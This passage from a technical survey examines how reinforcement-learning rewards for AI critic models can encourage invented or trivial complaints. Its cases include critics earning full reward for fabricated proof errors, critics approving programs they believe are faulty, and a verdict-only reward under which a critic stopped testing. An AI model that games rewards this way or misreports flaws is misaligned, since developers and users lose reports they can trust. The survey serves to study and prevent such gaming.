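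People do miss real flaws. CriticGPT found serious problems in answers that raters had called flawless. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) looked at cases where AI judges flagged factual errors in answers that avoided a particular false claim. These flags were false positives by the study's automatic labels, but when people reviewed 25 of them, they confirmed none as false alarms. Twenty-two pointed to real errors of another kind, two came from labeling mistakes and one was unclear.

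Unmatched complaints aren't always right, though. In *RTLReviewBench*, people reviewed 50 complaints about hardware designs after AI judges had marked the complaints as spurious, and found that 48 were false. A reference critique is probably a fairer standard for a small design with one known defect than for a long answer that could have many.

Lai and colleagues reply that the problem is more theoretical than practical. Strong models such as GPT-5 rarely disagreed with the reference reasons, which suggests that good reasoning tends to converge. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote those references, so this may only show that strong language models agree with each other. When Wang and colleagues compared models' reasons with human ones, even the best model gave only about 40% of the human reasons. The two studies measure agreement differently, but the second result is consistent with there being many valid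 reasons that the human critics didn't give.

Li and colleagues' checklist avoids this objection because it doesn't penalize extra points, but that means it doesn't penalize most invented ones either. Comparing a model's critique with a human's doesn't show whether an extra point is a real flaw the human missed or a fabricated one, so a developer who uses the comparison has to choose between the risk of penalizing valid points and the risk of letting invented ones pass.

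Another approach, which requires no human critiques, is to check the reasons against the answers. Sun and colleagues break a critique into separate claims and score it on whether those claims are supported by the evidence, cover the important issues and justify the verdict. When several critiques reach the same right verdict, training favors the best-supported one. The share of reasons whose conclusions didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%, and the share that called an answer correct without concrete evidence fell from 35.0% to 25.1%.

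The researchers also edited answers to change an important detail and checked whether the critic changed its assessment. One critic did so 64.5% of the time before training and 88.9% afterwards, so its reasons depended more on what the answers said after training. But language models judge which issues are important and whether the evidence supports each claim, so the critic can still earn a reward for a false complaint that those models accept.

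## Can training reward only the flaws that survive a check?

Yes, and this kind of training has produced more accurate critics in mathematics and programming. But the reward is only as reliable as the check, and models that check complaints tend to accept them.

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic that reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Experts scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the critic's first reward was

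1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

Suppose the proof is correct, so the expert's score is 1. A critic that finds nothing wrong earns a reward of 1. A critic that invents a small gap and scores the proof 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that invents a fatal error and scores it 0 earns 0. But when the proof is fatally flawed, any critique that ends in a score of 0 earns the full reward, even if every error it names is made up.

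To close this loophole, DeepSeek added a meta-verifier, a model that reads the proof and the critique and checks whether the named flaws exist and justify the score. It rates the critique 0 if all the named flaws are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, the rating is 1, unless the critique is inaccurately worded or its score doesn't fit the flaws. Training then multiplies the first reward by this rating. If the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the rewards change like this:

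| Proof | Critique | First reward | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | Real error, score 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatally flawed | Real error and an invented one, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fatally flawed | Invented errors only, score 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | No errors, score 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Invented minor error, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new reward also encourages the critic to report fewer flaws. Under the meta-verifier's instructions, a critique that names no defects is acceptable even if the proof has obvious errors. Suppose a proof is sound except for a possible minor gap. Under the first reward, reporting the gap has a higher expected reward than calling the proof perfect if the gap is more than 50% likely to be real. Under the multiplied reward, the threshold is 67%, because a false report now gets 0 while wrongly calling the proof perfect still gets 0.5.

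A critic that has already found a fatal error has even less reason to report another flaw. A second complaint can't raise its reward, and if the complaint is 10% likely to be false, it lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.95. This does little harm if the critic's job is to score proofs, since one fatal error is enough to determine the score, but it matters more to someone who wants a full list of what to fix.

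### How DeepSeek trained the checker

Experts rated critiques by an early version of the critic as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings through reinforcement learning. Its reward, like the critic's first reward, depended only on how close its rating was to the expert's. The meta-verifier could therefore reach the right rating for bad reasons, but this does less harm because the critic's training uses only the rating.

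With the new reward, the average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1 on proofs held back from training, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before.

However, the meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, and the critic had just been rewarded in training for high ratings from the same model. Some of the gain may come from complaints that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts. Shao and colleagues don't report how experts would have rated the critiques before and after. The critic could also raise its average by dropping doubtful complaints, without finding any more real flaws. Its accuracy didn't change, though, so it didn't simply start approving everything.

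### Votes instead of experts

As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automated procedure:

1. The critic writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports flaws, the meta-verifier makes several independent checks. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
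3. If enough valid critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no complaint holds up, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the proof is thrown out or goes to an expert.

All the labels in the last two rounds of training came from this procedure, and they agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

Voting works when the checks make different mistakes. If each check is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If all five checks make the same mistake, the vote is no better than one check.

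*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on solutions to math problems. A model judged every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict decided whether the step was labeled correct. The researchers labeled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Training data was also better than with a single check when the model criticized and revised its first check, but voting on each step worked best.

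A known final answer was a poor substitute for checking the steps. When given the correct answer, the model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached it and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Critics trained on the resulting labels did slightly worse than critics trained on the step-by-step votes.

### Matching complaints to errors that experts marked

Models are poor judges of critiques when they have nothing to compare them with, as the test on 49 critiques showed, so another approach gives the checker an expert's list of errors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, did this for proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Mathematicians marked the first fatal error in each proof, along with any "recoverable" errors before it, such as typos and small omissions. A complaint counts as correct only if it points to a marked step, gives essentially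 the same reason as the expert and fits what the proof says. The critic then earns:

| Critique | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, all the marked errors, no significant false claims | 1 |
| Finds the fatal error but misses smaller ones or adds a few minor false claims | 0.75 |
| Rejects a flawed proof but misses the fatal error or makes serious false claims | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

A critic can still earn half the reward by rejecting a flawed proof for invented reasons, while DeepSeek's meta-verifier would give it nothing. But the expert's list makes the check much more reliable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which did the matching, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

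The expert may have overlooked real errors, as with the human critiques in the previous section. The rules allow for unmarked errors only after the first fatal one. The expert doesn't have to list errors past that point, so a complaint about a later step isn't counted as false merely because nobody marked that step.

Kong and colleagues built up their training method one change at a time and tested it on 94 proofs that the critic hadn't trained on:

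| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and matching errors | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Plus more expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Plus repaired proofs without errors | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus a rule that all eight critiques must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

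Rewarding matched errors helped the critic reject invalid proofs, but the gain of about five points is weak evidence because the test included so few proofs. It did almost nothing to help the critic accept valid proofs. With either reward, the acceptance rate for valid proofs was about ten points lower than before training, even though a false alarm on a valid proof earned no reward.

Balancing the data helped far more. The expert-marked proofs were mostly flawed, and adding more of them made the critic reject even more valid proofs. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, which added about 1,200 valid examples. With these included, the share of valid proofs that the critic accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points. This fits the earlier arithmetic about training on mostly flawed answers, and suggests that a penalty for false complaints can't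 make up for badly skewed data. But the table covers only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the critic invented fewer errors in the proofs it was right to reject.

### Testing the claim outside the model

Some complaints can be tested without asking a model's opinion. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic reads a short biography and picks out a fact that is probably wrong, which a fact-checking tool looks up in Wikipedia. If it reads a program instead, it proposes a test case that the program is likely to fail. If the check confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the model that wrote the biography or program earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. A false complaint therefore earns the critic nothing, whereas in a debate without a validator it could still win a vote.

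The quality of the check made a large difference. When a small Qwen model wrote eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 61.9% to 81.7%. With random results in place of the fact-checker's, the share fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

The generator's factual accuracy improved much more than the critic's precision might suggest. Early in training, the critic's complaints were often minor or wrong. After 16 rounds, about 60% of the facts it challenged were actually correct. When the researchers left the critic untrained, the figure was about 81%, because the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic usually looked for. The design makes some false alarms unavoidable, since the critic has to challenge something even when it can't find an error. This is acceptable for training a generator, but a code reviewer with 40% precision would be frustrating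 to work with.

For code, the check can be to run the program. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a critic called Arbiter on solutions to programming-contest problems. Arbiter can write and run its own tests, but it can't see the official tests or a correct solution. To reject a program, it must submit a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. A separate system then checks that the problem's rules allow this input and compares the program's output with that of a correct solution. The reward for rejecting a faulty program comes in parts:

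| What the critic gets right | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program is faulty | 0.05 |
| The script runs | 0.05 |
| The rules allow the input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| The type of failure (for example, too slow) | 0.05 |

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the critic could earn a high reward without testing anything. Its tool calls fell from an average of 4.9 per program to less than one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

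After training with the reward for working counterexamples, Arbiter found inputs that broke 62.7% of the faulty programs, up from 40.6% before. Its accuracy in judging a separate set of good and bad programs also rose, from 71.4% to 87.4%. Arbiter gets a bonus for breaking a program that passed all the official tests, so the check can reward even a flaw that nobody knew about.

The check covers the input but not Arbiter's written explanation. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of these explanations. Excluding programs that didn't compile, Arbiter had a working counterexample for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of those that were wrong or empty. A working counterexample is therefore good evidence that the explanation is right, but this reward sometimes rewards a false explanation and often gives very little for a true one.

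Such a small reward for unproven bugs also encourages the critic to stay silent. Suppose the critic is 75% sure that a program is faulty but can't find an input that breaks it. Rejecting the program earns a reward of at most about 0.2. Accepting it earns 1 if the program is correct, so the expected reward is 0.25, and the critic does better by approving a program it believes is probably broken.

Deng and colleagues tested an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the critic accepted only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

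### Penalties for false comments in code review

Contest problems have precise rules and a correct solution to compare with, but ordinary code review usually has neither. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out that a patch either passes its hidden tests or fails them, while no equivalent test exists for a review comment. Running the code can confirm that a function crashes on an empty list, but not that a design will be hard to maintain.

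*CIVER* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the code that the comment is about. A model scores how likely each comment is to be valid. For a comment that a function crashes on an empty list, fixing the crash should lower the score. Training penalizes the model if the score doesn't fall enough, or if it changes after an unrelated edit. This teaches the model to base its score on the defect, and the reviewer can then use the scores to choose which comments to keep. But the training still requires real defects and repairs that remove them.

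Other AI reviewers are trained with a penalty for length, which is easier to measure than truth. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a review for covering a checklist drawn from the code change. Since a longer review is likely to cover more of the list, the reward also includes a penalty based on the review's length relative to a reference. As with the word limits in debate training, a false comment is still penalized no more than a true one of the same length.

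### Is checking a flaw easier than finding one?

Like Saunders and colleagues, Shao and colleagues assume that checking is easier. They add that models learn to check from fewer examples. This is plausible for proofs, where everything the checker needs is on the page.

Rewarding only the flaws that survive a check is less plausible when the complaint is about something missing. To confirm that a piece of code is never used, a checker has to search everywhere it might be used. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review comment that read only "Unused import". The model checking it searched the file, couldn't find the import and was about to reject the comment. The comment was true, but the model was looking at the old version of the file, from before the change under review added the import.

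They tested this skill on 359 comments about real software projects, 130 of them false. The models could search the code before deciding:

| Checker | True comments accepted | False comments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, trained for this task | 98.7% | 37.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% |

These checkers would be very poor sources of reward. Suppose a critic gets a reward of 1 when the checker accepts a claim and a penalty of 1 when the checker rejects it. A false claim would then earn an average of 0.58 with GLM-5.3 as the checker, and 0.25 even with Sentinel. To remove the incentive to invent problems, the checker would have to reject more than half of the false claims, or the penalty would have to be about 3.8 times the reward for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 times for Sentinel.

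The test may exaggerate the problem, though. Of the 435 false comments in the full collection, only 65 were mistakes by human reviewers. The researchers made the other 370 by altering true comments, for example by reversing a "not", swapping the name of a function or attaching the comment to the wrong part of the code. A model could easily respond to the intended meaning and accept the comment despite the slip. Pan and colleagues gave credit when a model explicitly corrected the error, but not when it accepted the comment without mentioning the error. The test may also understate the problem, because these false comments weren't designed to fool a particular checker, while a critic in training would gradually find the kinds of false claim that its checker accepts most often.

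The form of a complaint also affects how easily a model can check it. A vague written explanation can pass a check that a box drawn around the wrong part of an image would fail. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) compared the two forms when training a critic of images. The boxes worked substantially better when the researchers also separated the training objectives instead of combining them, as DeepSeek does by multiplying them.

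### When critic and checker miss the same error

DeepSeek's final critic learned both to write critiques and to check them. A model that checks critiques like its own may misunderstand a step in the same way the critique did, and more votes won't reveal the mistake.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad that accepted a proof only if two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgments. Of the 300 proofs examined on practice problems, 25 passed. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave 23 of these full marks, one a small deduction, and one zero. The proof that got zero relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a simple counterexample disproves its answer. A third version of Nemotron also gave this proof full marks all eight times, so all 24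 Nemotron judgments of it were wrong.

Using models from other companies doesn't guarantee independence either. At the 2026 Olympiad, both the Nemotron checkers and the outside jury estimated a total of about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems where the graders awarded one point each. Although the difference is only two points, the checkers and the jury made the same mistake on the same proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a blind spot that the models share.

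If DeepSeek's labeling procedure were applied to a proof like the one with the false symmetry claim, and no critique identified the error, the proof would get a label of 1. A later critic that did notice the error would then get no reward for scoring the proof 0, so training would teach it to miss such errors too. But checkers that miss an error on their own may still recognize it once a critique points it out. The Nemotron results don't test this, because the checkers weren't given a critique that pointed out the error.

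Choosing checkers with different weaknesses helps more than adding votes. On the practice problems, one version of Nemotron wrongly accepted eight proofs. A second strict version caught six of these, while a more lenient one caught only two. Requiring both strict versions to accept a proof reduced the share of bad proofs accepted to 1.1%, but it also rejected 81.3% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. That is tolerable in a search that keeps trying, since a rejected proof can be revised. If the same verdicts were used as labels to train a critic, they would mark most of these correct proofs as flawed and reward the critic for finding fault with them.

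### True but trivial complaints

Most nitpicks would pass even a perfect check for whether flaws exist, because they are true. DeepSeek's reward discourages them only when they affect the score. A critic that reports a fatal error and adds ten accurate remarks about notation keeps its full reward, because every complaint passes the check. If it reports only the notation problems and gives the proof 0, the meta-verifier should halve the reward because the score doesn't fit the complaints.

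Running code has a similar limit outside programming contests, because it can show that a bug is real but not that it matters. In a contest, a program is wrong if it fails on any permitted input, so every such failure matters. In everyday software, a critic could prove that a program crashes when a surname is a million letters long, but few teams would want to hear about that bug before one that deletes files.

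Even strong models have trouble judging which flaws matter. When Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a critic, without applying their training, it rejected 95 valid proofs. It was too strict in 94 of these cases, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A checker that tests only whether the proof skips a step would confirm many of these complaints.

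Their own reward handles severity better because it treats a missed fatal error as worse than a missed typo. But to earn the full reward, the critic must still report every typo and small omission that the expert marked before the fatal error. If a proof has only such slips, the critic has to reject it to earn anything. This makes sense if the critic is meant to grade proofs as strictly as the experts did, but if its readers mainly want to know whether the argument works, it rewards complaints they would rather skip.

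## Does rewarding critiques for the fixes they produce stop false criticism?

A developer can reward a critique based on what happens when the generator acts on it, rather than checking the critique's claims. This discourages complaints that lead the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But a false complaint that doesn't make the answer worse isn't penalized, and some versions of the reward make the critic approve too many wrong answers.

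Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator answers a question.
2. The critic reads the answer and writes a critique.
3. The generator reads the critique and revises its answer.
4. A test, a known correct answer or a judge shows whether the revised answer is good, and the critic's reward depends on the result.

A refinement reward scores a critique by the fixes it produces. Researchers usually keep the generator unchanged, so the critic can raise its reward only by writing critiques that lead to better revisions. Nobody has to judge whether a complaint is true, which helps because the checkers in the previous section accepted many false complaints about code.

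### Training a code critic on test results

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the simplest form of this reward in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CTRL, gives the critic a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and the training set had 18,820 programming problems.

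The critic first learned by imitation. The researchers ran each program and gave the model a hint based on the result, such as the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test. The model wrote a critique without mentioning the hint, and the critic then learned to produce such critiques without seeing the hints. During reinforcement learning, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and training favored those that led to revised programs that passed the tests.

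These are the results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision:

| Critic | Programs that pass | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The last two columns are shares of all programs, which makes the damage look small. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, so the imitation-trained critic caused the generator to break about 38% of those. Reinforcement learning cut this to about 11%. This is good evidence that a refinement reward can discourage the most harmful false criticism.

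This is weaker evidence about false criticism in general, because Xie and colleagues don't report how many correct programs the critic faulted but the generator didn't break. The critic's verdicts also hardly improved during reinforcement learning, with macro-F1 rising from 68.6% to 69.1%. The critic may have learned more about giving safe advice than about recognizing correct programs.

On MBPP+, a set of easier problems, 77.8% of the programs were correct at the start. The untrained critic repaired 3.49% of all programs and broke 3.49%, for no net gain. The CTRL critic repaired fewer, 2.43%, but broke only 1.43%, so its advantage here came partly from doing less harm.

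One of the printed critiques shows how a false claim can earn this reward. The task was to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that have at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted the substrings that meet each condition and added the two totals, so it counted a substring twice if it met both. For the string "10" with k = 1, it returns 6, although the string has only three substrings.

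The critique mentions the real bug, the overlap, but also falsely claims that the program skips some substrings. It then recommends checking each substring to see whether either condition holds. That fix would give the right count, so a reward for passing the tests would go to the whole critique, including the false claim.

### How small changes to the reward reverse the critic's bias

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three refinement rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They first trained the generator to follow critiques faithfully and then kept it fixed. The plain reward depends only on whether the revised answer is right. The improvement reward subtracts the score of the first answer, and the correction reward gives most of its credit for repairs:

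| First answer | Revised answer | Plain | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain and improvement rewards both made the critic overly conservative. It mostly encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone, so the generator broke fewer right answers but didn't repair many more wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic aggressive, and the generator repaired more wrong answers but kept breaking right ones. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

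Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards depend on the generator's answers and not directly on the critic's verdict. A short calculation gives a more specific reason.

Let e be the probability that an answer is wrong, given what the critic can tell about it. Assume that approval leaves the answer unchanged, and that criticism fixes a wrong answer and breaks a right one with the same probability s.

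Under the plain reward, approval earns 1 − e on average, and criticism earns es + (1 − e)(1 − s). Criticism therefore earns more when

es > (1 − e)s, which means e > 1/2

Under the correction reward, approval earns 0.2(1 − e), and criticism earns es + 0.2(1 − e)(1 − s). Criticism now earns more when

es > 0.2(1 − e)s, which means e > 1/6

So the plain reward favors criticism only if the answer is more likely wrong than right, while the correction reward favors it even if the answer is 80% likely to be right.

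The improvement reward equals the plain reward minus the score of the first answer. The critic can't affect that score, since the generator has already written the answer. Subtracting it lowers the reward for every critique by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the same and the threshold is again 1/2. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the assumption about s. The result fits the finding that both rewards made the critic conservative, although the two could still differ in how noisy or fast training is.

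Without a critic, this generator gets about 66% of the GSM8K test questions right, so a typical answer is 34% likely to be wrong before the critic has read it. That lies between the two thresholds. If s is 0.3, a critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones would earn these average rewards:

| Strategy | Plain reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
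| Criticize every answer | 0.56 | 0.19 |

A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should approve everything under one reward and criticize everything under the other. A critic that can judge most answers with near certainty would do neither. The choice of reward matters most for answers the critic can't judge confidently, and a 3-billion-parameter model probably can't judge many answers confidently.

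### Adding a reward for the verdict

Critique-RL's remedy is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the original answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the generator doesn't revise anything. In the second, the critic receives the plain refinement reward plus β times the verdict reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic produced by the first stage. The paper gives β as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix.

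In the calculation above, criticism's advantage over approval is s(2e − 1) under the plain reward. Adding the verdict reward changes this to (s + β)(2e − 1). The threshold stays at 1/2, but the verdict makes a bigger difference to the reward. If criticism changes only one answer in ten, a β of 0.2 triples the difference. This should help most when the generator rarely changes its answers, because the plain reward is then nearly the same for good and bad verdicts.

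Xi and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ran CTRL on the same problems for comparison:

| Generator and critic size | Critic | Right answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None | 36.9% | – |
| 3 billion | CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| 3 billion | Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| 7 billion | None | 45.7% | – |
| 7 billion | CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
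| 7 billion | Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The verdicts improved much more than the revised answers did. The gains were also smaller on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, where the larger generator's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.8%. A critic trained only by imitation did worse, lowering accuracy there to about 59%.

When the researchers removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdict accuracy on MATH fell from 82.8% to 77.7%, and the generator's final accuracy fell from 48.6% to 47.3%. Replacing the plain reward with the correction reward in that stage lowered final accuracy less, to 47.7%. The calculation would predict this smaller effect, because with s at 0.3 and β at 0.2, the verdict reward raises the correction reward's threshold from 17% to 34%, which gives the critic much less reason to be aggressive.

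Xi and colleagues come closer than most to measuring false criticism of right answers. For their early GSM8K experiments, they plot verdict accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, along with how often revisions made right answers wrong. But their main results combine verdicts on right and wrong answers, and they didn't count invented problems within critiques. They also had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques that had each led to a successful repair of a wrong answer. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality, but this test didn't cover critiques of right answers.

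### Other ways to reward a revision

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a refinement reward only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong answer. The critic gets 1 for a correct verdict. After a correct rejection, the generator revises the answer eight times, and the critic also gets the share of revisions that are right. A critic that rejects a right answer therefore loses the verdict reward, even if the generator would have kept that answer despite the critique.

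This reward slightly favors criticism, because rejecting a wrong answer can earn up to 2 while approving a right one earns only 1. If e is the critic's estimate of the probability that an answer is wrong, and a is the share of revisions that succeed, then rejecting earns e(1 + a) on average and approving earns 1 − e. Rejecting therefore earns more when e is above 1/(2 + a), which is between 33% and 50% depending on a. The critic never gains by rejecting an answer it rates as more than two-thirds likely to be right.

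Tang and colleagues wanted a refinement reward because accurate verdicts hadn't led to useful critiques. An imitation-trained critic gave correct verdicts on 80.6% of answers to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), but its advice raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. They found that the advice was vague and that correct verdicts often rested on flawed or superficial reasoning. The 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because the generator got only 14.4% of the problems right, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been correct about 86% of the time.

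The generator reached 21.2% after training with both kinds of reward, compared with 19.6% after training for just as long on verdicts alone, so the refinement reward added 1.6 points. With a stronger reasoning model, adding the refinement reward raised accuracy on the 2025 exam from 55.1% to 56.3% but lowered it on the 2024 exam from 73.5% to 72.8%.

The paper doesn't give a separate rate of false criticism. It reports an F1 score for locating errors in solutions, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The better of the two critics scored 72.3% on Olympiad problems. It must therefore have accepted at least 57% of the correct solutions, which would be the share if it had located every error in the flawed ones. The true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the F1 score alone. The other critic's outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500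 during reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues took this as a sign of more detailed analysis, but they didn't report how much of the added criticism was true.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* extends the idea to tasks without a single right answer, such as conversation and summarization. Its method, RCO, has the generator revise an answer five times for each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original answer, in both orders to reduce bias. A critique's reward is the share of these comparisons that its revisions win, with ties counting as half.

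If the critic approves an answer and the generator leaves it alone, every comparison should be a tie, which gives a reward of 0.5. A complaint gets a higher reward if the judge usually prefers the revised version. In the paper's tests, the generator's revisions without a critique scored 72.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. The reward therefore favors objecting to almost any answer, including a good one that the generator can polish. Many of the revisions were real improvements, though. On GSM8K, revising without a critique raised accuracy from 42.1% to 54.4%.

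RCO produced more useful critiques. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic with it raised the score of the revisions from 75.8% to 84.3% and accuracy on GSM8K from 58.1% to 71.0%. But the main results don't show how often the critic faulted right answers or caused the generator to change them to wrong ones.

The best argument for RCO is its comparison with a critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques. People preferred RCO's critiques by only 38% to 29.5%, but they preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27%. On conversation tasks, they preferred the other critic's critiques, which tended to be more thorough but vaguer and sometimes contained mistakes. Rewarding the revision gave the critic less credit for looking thorough, which raters and judges tend to overvalue.

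Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, approach false criticism from the other side by training the generator to withstand it. No critic learns anything here. After the generator answers a science question, it receives feedback from a fixed set of templates that agree, disagree or ask it to check its work. The feedback contains no information about the right answer. The generator is then rewarded according to how its answer changed:

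| First answer | Answer after feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Rewarding only the final answer barely helped a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, which repaired 3.89% of its answers and broke 3.72%. Separating the four outcomes raised repairs to 7.54% and lowered breakages to 3.33%, and further adjustments to the training lowered breakages to 1.68%. The complete system adds a second model to settle on a final answer, which raised repairs to 13.54% but also raised breakages to 4.58%, above the untrained model's 2.68%.

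The same rewards could train a critic, though Xu and colleagues didn't try this. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1.1 more than leaving it wrong, and breaking a right answer earns 1.6 less than leaving it right. Under the earlier assumptions, criticizing an answer would raise the expected reward only if the answer were more than 59% likely to be wrong. A critic trained this way would raise fewer false alarms than one trained on the plain reward, but it would also let more errors pass.

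The five methods differ in how much their results reveal about right answers:

| Method | What earns the reward | What the researchers measured about right answers |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | The revised program passes its tests | How often revisions broke them |
| Critique-RL | A right revision and a correct verdict | How often revisions broke them, and verdicts on them in early experiments |
| RefCritic | A correct verdict, plus repairs of wrong answers | Only a score combined with wrong answers |
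| RCO | The judge prefers the revision | Neither false criticism nor breakages |
| ReCrit | The generator repairs or keeps its answer | How often template feedback broke them |

None of the five reports the share of complaints about right answers that were invented or trivial.

### Bad critiques that lead to good revisions

A refinement reward gives the critic no reason to avoid nitpicks or invented problems when the resulting changes leave the program working. Suppose a program already passes its tests and the critic asks for clearer variable names. The generator renames the variables, the tests still pass, and the critic earns a reward of 1, the same as if it had approved the program. The critic can also earn 1 by warning about an error that can't occur, since the generator may respond by adding a check that never runs.

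*ProCrit* (2026) describes a critic for sarcasm detection whose reward treats feedback as neutral if it brings no visible improvement. A separate part of the reward penalizes the critic for giving a correct answer a low score. This discourages false verdicts, but the critic can still give a correct answer a high score and add a pointless remark without penalty.

Bad advice also goes unpunished if the generator ignores it. The thresholds from the earlier calculation depend on how easily criticism breaks right answers compared with how easily it repairs wrong ones:

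| How often criticism breaks right answers | Plain or improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as often as it repairs wrong ones | 67% | 29% |
| Equally often | 50% | 17% |
| Half as often | 33% | 9% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

The last row describes a generator like the one ReCrit aims for, which never gives up a right answer. With that generator, the critic loses no reward by criticizing everything. Users of the generator would be better off, but anyone who reads the critiques would see more false complaints. A generator that follows critiques faithfully tests them better, which is a good reason to train it that way, as Xi and colleagues did. A verdict reward also helps, because it penalizes a false rejection even if the generator ignores it. If criticism repairs 30% of wrong answers and never breaks right ones, a β of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0% under the plain reward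 to 29%.

A strong generator can also fix an answer when the critic's diagnosis is wrong. Xi and colleagues paired their critics with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. Without a critic, the model answered 21.6% correctly. A critic trained by imitation raised this to 29.8%, although only 24.4% of its verdicts were correct, about what a critic would get by approving every answer. The Critique-RL critic was right in 51.1% of its verdicts, about twice as often, but the generator's accuracy with it was only 30.4%. With this generator, the quality of the revision was a poor measure of the critic's judgment.

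Some of the improvement comes simply from a second attempt. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this on writing tasks by changing only the feedback that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model received before revising:

| Feedback | Gain in writing score |
|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique from a different example | 0.55 |
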